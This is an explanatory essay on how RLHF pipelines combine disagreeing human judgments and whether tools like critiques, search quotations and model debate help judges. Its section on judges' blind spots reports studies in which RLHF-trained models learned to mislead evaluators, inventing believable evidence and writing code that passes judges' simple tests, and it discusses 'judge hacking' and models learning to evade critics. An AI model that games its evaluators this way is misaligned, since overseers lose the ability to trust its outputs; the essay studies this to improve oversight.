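| Rule | What the reward model learns from | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One win per pair, for the response with more votes | A |
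| Keeping every label | All 300 verdicts | B |
| Soft labels | One record per pair with the split, such as "A beats B, 55%" | B |
| Averaging | The mean rating of each response | B (4.45, against 3.20 for A) |
| Discarding contested items | Only pairs on which at least 80% of judges agree | B beats C, but A has no record |
| Modelling each judge | A prediction of every judge's answer | Depends on whose predictions the developer counts |
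| Protecting the worst-served group | A separate score from each group | B (neither group rates it below 4) |

Using soft labels gives the same Bradley–Terry fit as keeping every label here because every pair has the same number of judges. If some pairs had more judges than others, keeping every label would give those pairs more weight.

Averaging is the only one of the first five rules that takes into account how strongly people feel. Suppose the 55 rate A 5, B 2 and C 1, and the 45 rate B 5, C 4 and A 3. A now wins with an average of 4.10 to B's 3.35, although nobody's ranking has changed. But averaging is only reliable if judges use the scale in the same way, and strict and lenient judges do not.

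There is a case for choosing either A or B. Most judges put A first, and A beats each rival in a direct vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a vote on favourite colours in which three of five people put blue first but red wins, and calls the result counterintuitive. A win for B would be similar, but a developer who wants to avoid responses that many users dislike might prefer it, because 45 judges put A last and none put B last.

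### Why fitting every vote makes B the winner

The Bradley–Terry fit to the raw votes gives B a score of about 0.53, A a score of 0 and C a score of −0.99. No set of three scores can reproduce the judges' votes exactly, so the fit compromises:

| Pair | Judges' votes | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, but they are right in total. At the point where the loss is smallest, each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins:

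$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

A's predicted win rates, 0.37 and 0.73, have the same sum as its observed win rates, 0.55 and 0.55. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the responses by total wins, with B first at 145, A second at 110 and C last at 45. Voting theorists call ranking by total wins the Borda count.

Under this rule, a response that nobody ranks first can determine which of the other two wins. Without C, the fit puts A ahead of B by 0.2. With C included, B gains 100 wins against C and A gains only 55, which puts B ahead by 35 wins overall. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding similar options can change a Borda winner. Here, adding a near-copy of C that every judge ranked just below it would widen B's lead to 80 wins.

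The result also depends on how often judges see each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no set of scores matches the votes, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example, A overtakes B if judges compare B with C less than one eighth as often as the other two pairs. Changing how the pipeline picks pairs can therefore change the winner even if the judges' opinions stay the same.

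### Differences between judges that the data leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the Borda result for "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judge's answer but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or a lapse of attention. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

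Hidden context does little harm if the differences between judges behave like random noise with the same pattern for every response, because the fitted scores then rank responses by their average value to people. The ranking can go wrong when some responses matter far more to one group than to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Suppose that reading about the grant takes 1 point of value from 80% of users and gives 20 points to the other 20%. Users gain 3.2 points on average from reading about it, but the response without the grant wins 80% of comparisons.

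Comparisons do not record the size of a benefit, so even unlimited data may not be enough to rank options by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone. Fitting a model to numerical ratings can recover it. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes an advantage, since a small group with extreme views could otherwise dictate the result.

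The Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. In the example, 36 of A's 55 supporters could claim to prefer C to B. That would cut B's wins from 145 to 109 and make A the winner with 110. Hired judges rarely know how others will vote and have little stake in the result, but an organised group of users might know how others will vote and care who wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which takes the median of several separate fits so that judges gain little by voting dishonestly.

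### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value users can lose under an alignment method. They assume that each user assigns each response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could give users to the average value the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users may get only half of the possible value.

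Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

where $k$ measures how decisively users choose. With $k = 5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0.5 picks the better one 92% of the time, and $D$ is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population in which 10% of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 90% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.044. With $k = 5$, the votes on every pair split 50 to 50, because the minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's weak one. The votes therefore can't show that the first response is worth 0.10 to the average user and each of the others about 0.04.

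RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If training can move the model any distance from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is always above $D$ and at most $D^2$, or about 6.4 when $k = 5$. If the model must stay close to the reference model, the worst case grows exponentially with $k$. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never writes. To get that response's score roughly right, the fit puts two other responses in the wrong order, and the model then has to choose between those two. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

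An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the minimum, $D$. It looks for a model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against any other model within the same distance of the reference model, and it does this without learning scores.

These are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data, so they do not show how much satisfaction real chatbots lose. Gölz and colleagues also leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, which is closer to normal practice. Their result does apply to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with the same kind of fit. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which can distort the ranking.

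### Which voting principles RLHF satisfies

Voting theory judges a rule by principles, or axioms, instead of by satisfaction. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider four:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it ranks higher.
- Majority consistency: a response that more than half of judges put first ranks first.
- Condorcet consistency: a response that beats every other in a direct vote ranks first.
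- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's verdicts on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the result is that ranking.

In the worked example, the last three criteria all require A to come first. Of the four criteria, the Borda count guarantees only Pareto optimality. Xiao and colleagues prove that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting satisfies all four, because the scores then rank responses by how many opponents each one beats, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

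They also offer an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite failing these tests. Most pipelines have only one judge per pair, so every recorded vote is unanimous and the fit satisfies the Condorcet and pairwise majority principles. They call this "largely incidental", because pipelines use one judge to save money. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since the "majority" on each pair is one person. If a different random judge from the example decides each of the three pairs, B beats both rivals 45% of the time and A beats both only 30% of the time. In the other 25% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. A reward model also learns from thousands of similar prompts, so the single votes may together approximate the raw 55-to-45 split, which would bring the Borda result back.

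Real reward models are less flexible than the theory assumes, which causes a further problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that with the Bradley–Terry loss, and most other common losses, such a model can violate even Pareto optimality. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, which treats written principles as the voters, gives an example in which a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another receives a higher reward. More complex scoring formulas do not fix this, but data that cover the possible responses evenly do, in the limit of unlimited data. Ge and colleagues designed a replacement rule that satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*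 (2026) gives a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, whose solutions satisfy all four axioms.

The axioms are a debatable standard. An election for one seat must produce a single winner, but a chatbot can answer the same prompt in different ways. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that majority consistency has no clear meaning for a reward model, which does not choose a single winner. No rule can satisfy every reasonable demand, either. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that any rule meeting a short list of such demands must let one person decide everything.

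### Predicting each judge's answer

A developer can put off choosing a rule for combining judgments by predicting how each judge would answer, then deciding whose predictions to count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this for a toxic comment classifier in *Jury Learning*. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

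"Jury Learning" combines a language model, which represents the comment, with the kind of network used to recommend films. The system learns from each rater's past ratings and from survey answers such as age, gender and politics. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit, predicts each juror's rating and reports the median jury's verdict.

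Jury learning predicted an individual's rating with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier trained on combined labels. It also predicted a comment's average rating better, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. Eighteen people who moderate online communities each designed a jury. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's mix of raters would produce. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

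The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, since there is no standard outside the juries for which comments are toxic. Many raters had judged only about 20 comments, so predictions for one person rely on ratings from similar people and could attribute a typical view to someone who does not hold it. The researchers did not train a chatbot. Building a reward model the same way would require knowing which judge gave each verdict, and many preference datasets omit that information.

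### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built a system that trains a language model on several groups' preferences. They first tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, using GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42.0%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8% at equal sizes to 71.6% at ten to one.

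MaxMin-RLHF begins by sorting users into groups. It assigns each user to whichever reward model best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on its own users, and repeats until the groups settle. No one has to label the groups in advance, although the developer chooses how many there are. During reinforcement learning, each step then raises the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest:

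$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. The researchers trained Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared its answers to 50 prompts with those of the untrained version. The table gives win rates for three pairs of simulated groups. The second group in each pair is the one that was smaller in the ten-to-one data.

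| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups at ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one model without lowering the larger group's. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training the separate reward models on an even mix of users, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained on equal groups. The second group gained 8, 2 and 3 points over that model. The test used 50 prompts, so the two smaller gains could be chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from balancing the data.

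MaxMin-RLHF has too little data to learn a small group's preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the method needs a minority share of about 20% to bring the minority close to parity with the majority. It proposes that the groups' reward models share an internal representation, so that a small group's model can use what is learned about responses in general from the larger group's data.

Trying to raise the lowest score can also make groups equal without helping any of them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of combining rewards when each group keeps its own data. On one measure, taking the minimum across groups gave a fairness index of 0.99, nearly perfect equality, but the worst-served group scored only 0.28. Under another rule, alpha aggregation, the index was 0.97 and the worst-served group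 scored 0.31.

The "lowest" group is also poorly defined, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model can change which group appears worst served. To compare the groups, the developer must put their scores on a common scale, and choosing that scale means judging whose dissatisfaction counts for more.

Newer proposals avoid giving full control to the least satisfied group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size. This method can conflict with majority rule, and the paper proves that it is guaranteed to follow a consistent majority ranking only at one extreme setting. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) keeps separate reward signals for different preferences during training and reports smaller gaps between groups, though only in a controlled experiment.

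### Why judges disagree

Whether these rules are worth using depends on why judges disagree. A judge may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a wrong date. The prompt may be ambiguous. For example, someone who asks about Mercury may mean the planet or the metal, and each judge will prefer the reply that fits their own reading. Or judges may understand the prompt and the replies the same way, but one prefers a blunt answer and another a gentle one.

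A developer can partly separate these causes. Mistakes tend to disappear when a judge checks a source or answers again, and ambiguity shrinks when the user's intention becomes clear. Any disagreement that remains is probably about values. In the 2025 talk *The Limits of Preferences*, Valentina Pyatkin, a researcher on preference data, concluded that judges often disagree because they hold different viewpoints, not because they make errors. She also named underspecified questions as a challenge. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than a third of raters, on average, disagreed with a "toxic" label even after the researchers allowed for careless answers. They also cite a study in which even professional fact-checkers often disagreed, with all three agreeing on only half of the web pages they reviewed.

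Developers can also create disagreement by mixing answers to different questions. In HH-RLHF, some judges chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model's training data do not indicate which question each judge answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the data and on both together, then tested them on pairs of harmful and safe answers to jailbreak prompts.

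| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their proposed method, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. A wide range signals that people's judgments depend on something missing from the data. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness data, 77% with harmlessness data and 53% with both. The method could therefore detect that the combined data mixed two questions, even without labels indicating this.

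Detection alone did not make the reward model safer. When each response was scored by its average, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from scoring each response near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. The researchers did not use these reward models to train a chatbot.

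### Noise to remove or information to keep?

Removing disagreement is easiest to justify when a question has a right answer. If three judges each spot a false claim 80% of the time and work independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time, so keeping the minority's vote usually just records a mistake. Majority voting also satisfies the voting axioms that the raw fit violates, and a developer can explain it to the public in one sentence.

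Even for factual questions, though, it may be better to use three judgments to label three different pairs than to vote on one. Voting gives cleaner labels, while single judgments each have a 20% chance of error, but models tolerate that much random error quite well, as the noise experiments showed. Neither approach corrects errors that judges share.

The case for keeping disagreement is strongest on questions of taste and values, where the minority has made no mistake. Majority labels don't show how close a vote was, and losing that information can change the finished model a great deal. If a reference model writes A, B and C equally often and $\beta$ is 1, training on the raw votes makes it write B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. Training on majority labels, with no limit on the scores, makes it write A almost every time. Ali and colleagues also reduced toxicity the most when they kept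 every rating, although part of that gain probably came from having more data.

Even if a pipeline keeps every vote, developers must still decide how the model should respond when people disagree. Xiao and colleagues propose that if 60% of people prefer one response and 40% another, the model should give the two responses in those proportions. Users would then get the response they prefer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the model always followed the majority. Matching the proportions is still fairer to the minority, who would otherwise never get their preferred response. A chatbot that can ask users what they want can do better than either method.

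Discarding contested items is hardest to defend when judges understood the question and still disagreed, because it removes the cases where people differ most and leaves the model's behaviour there to chance. It makes more sense for prompts so unclear that judges were answering different questions, though rewriting the prompt and asking again would save the data. Whichever rule a developer prefers, storing each verdict with an anonymous code for the judge keeps the other rules available, since individual verdicts cannot be recovered from a majority vote.

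## Do tools that assist judges lead to better training?

No rule for combining judgments can correct a mistake that most judges share. Developers can instead give judges tools for finding the mistake, such as a search engine, a list of possible flaws written by another model, or a debate between two models. Many experiments have tested whether these tools make judges more accurate, but almost none have tested whether models trained on the resulting judgments behave better.

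### Errors that judges cannot spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model with RLHF changes judges' ability to notice its errors. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs. The judges, 35 freelance readers and 10 students who could program, earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

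The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. On the reading task, they used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. On the programming task, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
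|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, judges were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests that judges typically wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the judge's first test. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain their errors. When the researchers rewarded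 correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled judges far less often.

Researchers who re-ran the published code concluded that the set-up exaggerates the problem. The original training cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so a well-written made-up answer could score as highly as a correct one. When the researchers used a newer model, gave both models the full passages and added step-by-step reasoning, correctness rose along with the reward. The re-run covered only the reading task with the general reward and did not repeat the tests with human judges. The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in training and that real judges cannot check a long passage in a few minutes either.

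The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence about pipelines in which nobody can check the facts, since a model can then gain more by sounding right than by being right. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern in which evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating after RLHF, but the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were technically true but misleading.

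### Testing assistance on questions with known answers

Tools that assist judges matter most on questions nobody can answer, but researchers need to know the right answers to find out whether a tool helps. Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gets around this by using a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. In medicine, for example, people without medical training try to get reliable advice from a language model, whose training text includes more medical research than any doctor has read, along with outdated studies and bad advice from social media. They can use any method except consulting doctors or medical texts, and doctors then grade the advice. If it comes close to the doctors' standard, the method might also work on questions that no expert can answer.

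Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 words, for which participants had five minutes per question.

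| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, even though the model was unreliable. Participants learned to ask it for facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

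Each result comes from four people and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people per task but excluded one from each group for doing too well without help. The two excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, higher than the assisted groups' weighted votes. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but if the scores are real, finding better judges helped more than giving ordinary judges a tool. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which judges of hard questions would not see in practice.

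Assistance raised confidence as well as accuracy. On MMLU, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, above their assisted accuracy of 75%. When the weighted vote had the maximum possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

### Search results and quotations

One way to limit this problem is to show judges evidence without telling them what to conclude. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot, which careful human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. They built an AI rater that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common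 verdict, and measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed with it.

The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. When the AI's verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did not measurably lower accuracy.

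Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% on sentences the AI had got right but lowered it significantly on those it had got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right, but were not misled when it was wrong.

When raters with quotations judged the uncertain sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because some raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Unassisted raters and the AI together then scored 90.3%. Tools that help new judges may therefore make experienced judges less accurate.

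People also never saw the sentences the AI was confident about. Those sentences contained about three quarters of the errors remaining at 91.3% accuracy (calculated from the published figures). Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the method may do slightly worse on new material.

### Written critiques and marked passages

Some tools point out flaws directly. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's contractors to list everything wrong with summaries of long passages. Half the time, the contractors also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, and they could accept, edit or ignore each one. Some summaries contained a flaw that another contractor had hidden there. Contractors found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them, and they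 spent about the same time per task either way. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% with the critiques and 73% without).

These contractors were searching for flaws, whereas judges in most pipelines compare two responses. Saunders and colleagues had tried comparisons first, using the majority view of five unassisted people as the standard. Critiques written by people made a single judge significantly more accurate. The improvement from model-written critiques was so small that it could have been chance, and they dropped the experiment. Today's models write much better critiques, but the result shows that a tool can help people find flaws without helping them much to compare responses.

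A more modest tool marks the passage that needs checking. Saunders and colleagues highlighted the quotations that supported each critique, which saved contractors a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting text that appeared in both the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

OpenAI later combined critiques with marking in CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code by quoting passages and explaining what may be wrong with them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors first added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model and CriticGPT. Knowing where the bug was made it easier to tell a useful critique from one that merely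 sounded expert.

CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs deliberately inserted into code than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task. On ChatGPT's own errors, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote much more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. These assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs.

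The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the response with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases gave it a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" responses. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only responses in which it had reported a problem, and reading a critique may make reviewers harsher. But it shows that a critic can help a developer choose which old judgments to recheck.

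### Debate between models

A critique may be wrong, and a judge may be unable to tell. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and the judge chooses an answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had the full text and could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly. Each debate ran for three rounds with a limit of 900 words.

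Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate. They were right 78% of the time when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was the wrong one half the time, and 60% of the time without help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 arguments and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, because advisers improved most when defending wrong answers. But more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, since debate improved most on the side of the right answer. This is encouraging for training with debate, because training also pushes models towards whatever persuades a judge.

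These results rely on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a story that fits the wrong answer, and the judge couldn't tell. Jain and colleagues read earlier studies as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Their own raters saw two opposing AI arguments about each sentence and did no better than raters with no help. But those arguments were long, and the model had no training in arguing both sides.

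Later studies tried debate on less artificial questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries that judges could not already have known about. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 51% to 58%, but that rise could easily have been due to chance, so they may not have learned anything they could reuse.

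### How assistance can mislead

The best-documented harm is that judges defer to the AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a judge who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation may always follow it, so having a person involved adds nothing. Jain and colleagues' raters partly did this when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. A contractor who secretly pastes a question into a chatbot gets similar help, which gives developers another reason to worry about the practice. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

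A tool that helps judges find more real errors can still make their judgments worse if it also reports false ones. Suppose that 20 out of 100 programs have a serious bug. A judge working alone catches 10 bugs and never rejects a good program, so 10 verdicts are wrong. With the tool, the judge catches 16 bugs. But the tool also reports a bug in 24 of the 80 good programs, and the judge believes half of these reports. The judge now misses 4 bugs and rejects 12 good programs, so 16 verdicts are wrong, although a study that counted only the bugs caught would show an improvement.

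McAleese and colleagues found that critics that reported more problems also caught more real bugs. The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

The tool may also miss the same errors as the model it checks. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, and Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write both summaries and critiques. If neither the judge nor the tool recognises a mistake, adding the tool only makes the judge more confident. OpenAI reduced this risk by asking contractors to check that the critic missed each bug they added to the code in at least one of three attempts, so that much of its training data covered its weaknesses. Critics trained without the added bugs did much worse. But the contractors may not think of the mistakes a model would make by itself.

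A model can also detect a flaw without explaining it. Saunders and colleagues paired honest summaries with deliberately misleading ones. The model's estimate of whether a summary was flawed identified the honest one more often than a score based on its critiques did. A judge who reads only the critiques would miss some of what the model can detect.

### Do assisted judgments produce better models?

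There is good evidence that tools can make judges more accurate on some kinds of task. In the experiments described here, judges improved most when they lacked information and the tool gave them something they could check, such as a quotation. The evidence is weaker for comparisons of two whole responses. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether tools help with judging tact or fairness.

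None of the experiments on assisted human judges compared a model trained on assisted judgments with one trained on unassisted judgments. Bowman and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' answers. McAleese and colleagues call this comparison the ideal test, but they thought it too expensive and assumed that judges who catch more bugs will produce better models. They note that the assumption could fail if a critic replaces people's biases with new, consistent ones.

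Saunders and colleagues came closer by using critiques to select responses without any training. A model wrote several summaries and criticised each one, people rated how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the mildest criticism. Choosing from four summaries worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four. The results were noisy, but a decline would suggest that choosing from more summaries had begun to favour those whose flaws the critic missed.

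Assistance should help training most on questions that most judges get wrong. If a tool raises the share of judges who prefer the better response from 40% to 60%, training starts to reward that response instead of the worse one. Raising the share from 70% to 90% widens the Bradley–Terry score gap, but the better response already had the higher score. Models also tolerate random errors well, so a tool that makes judges slightly more accurate on easy questions may change a model very little. A tool that helps judges avoid mistakes that most of them make could change a model a great deal, even if both tools raise average accuracy by the same amount.

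Training would also be a harder test than any of these experiments, which used responses from models that had not learned to get past a judge using the tool. A model trained against CriticGPT's users might learn to write bugs that CriticGPT misses, just as the programming model learned to pass the tests that people write. The 2026 study of scientific discoveries calls exploiting judges' beliefs and biases "judge hacking". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which treats debate as a way to label responses for training, notes that safety arguments for debate training assume a trustworthy reward signal and depend on how training explores and converges. Those safety arguments must also account for debate arguments that are persuasive but too tangled for a judge to assess.

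In a direct test, researchers would give the same pairs of responses to judges with and without a tool, train the same starting model on each set of judgments, and repeat each run with several random seeds. They would then have to grade the finished models without the tool, for example with hidden tests for code or experts with plenty of time, because judges using the same tool would miss the same bugs.

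## When can an AI model replace human judges?

Search results and critiques leave the final verdict to a person. A developer can instead let a model give the verdict, which costs much less. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a commercial human labelling service. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The estimate leaves out the cost of training human judges and setting up the AI judge.

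### How an AI judge labels a pair

Lee and colleagues at Google gave the AI judge instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and a text with two summaries numbered 1 and 2. They recorded its preference as the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word, rescaled to add up to one. They then asked again with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results, because models often favour one position over the other.

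Suppose the judge gives summary A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second. The label is then 60%. With $p$ the averaged probability and $\Delta$ the score gap between A and B, the reward model minimises

$$L = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If a judge always favours the first summary, say by 90% to 10%, the average over both orders is 50%, which adds no information but does not teach the reward model to prefer the wrong summary. The rest of the pipeline is the same as with human judges.

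### Constitutional AI

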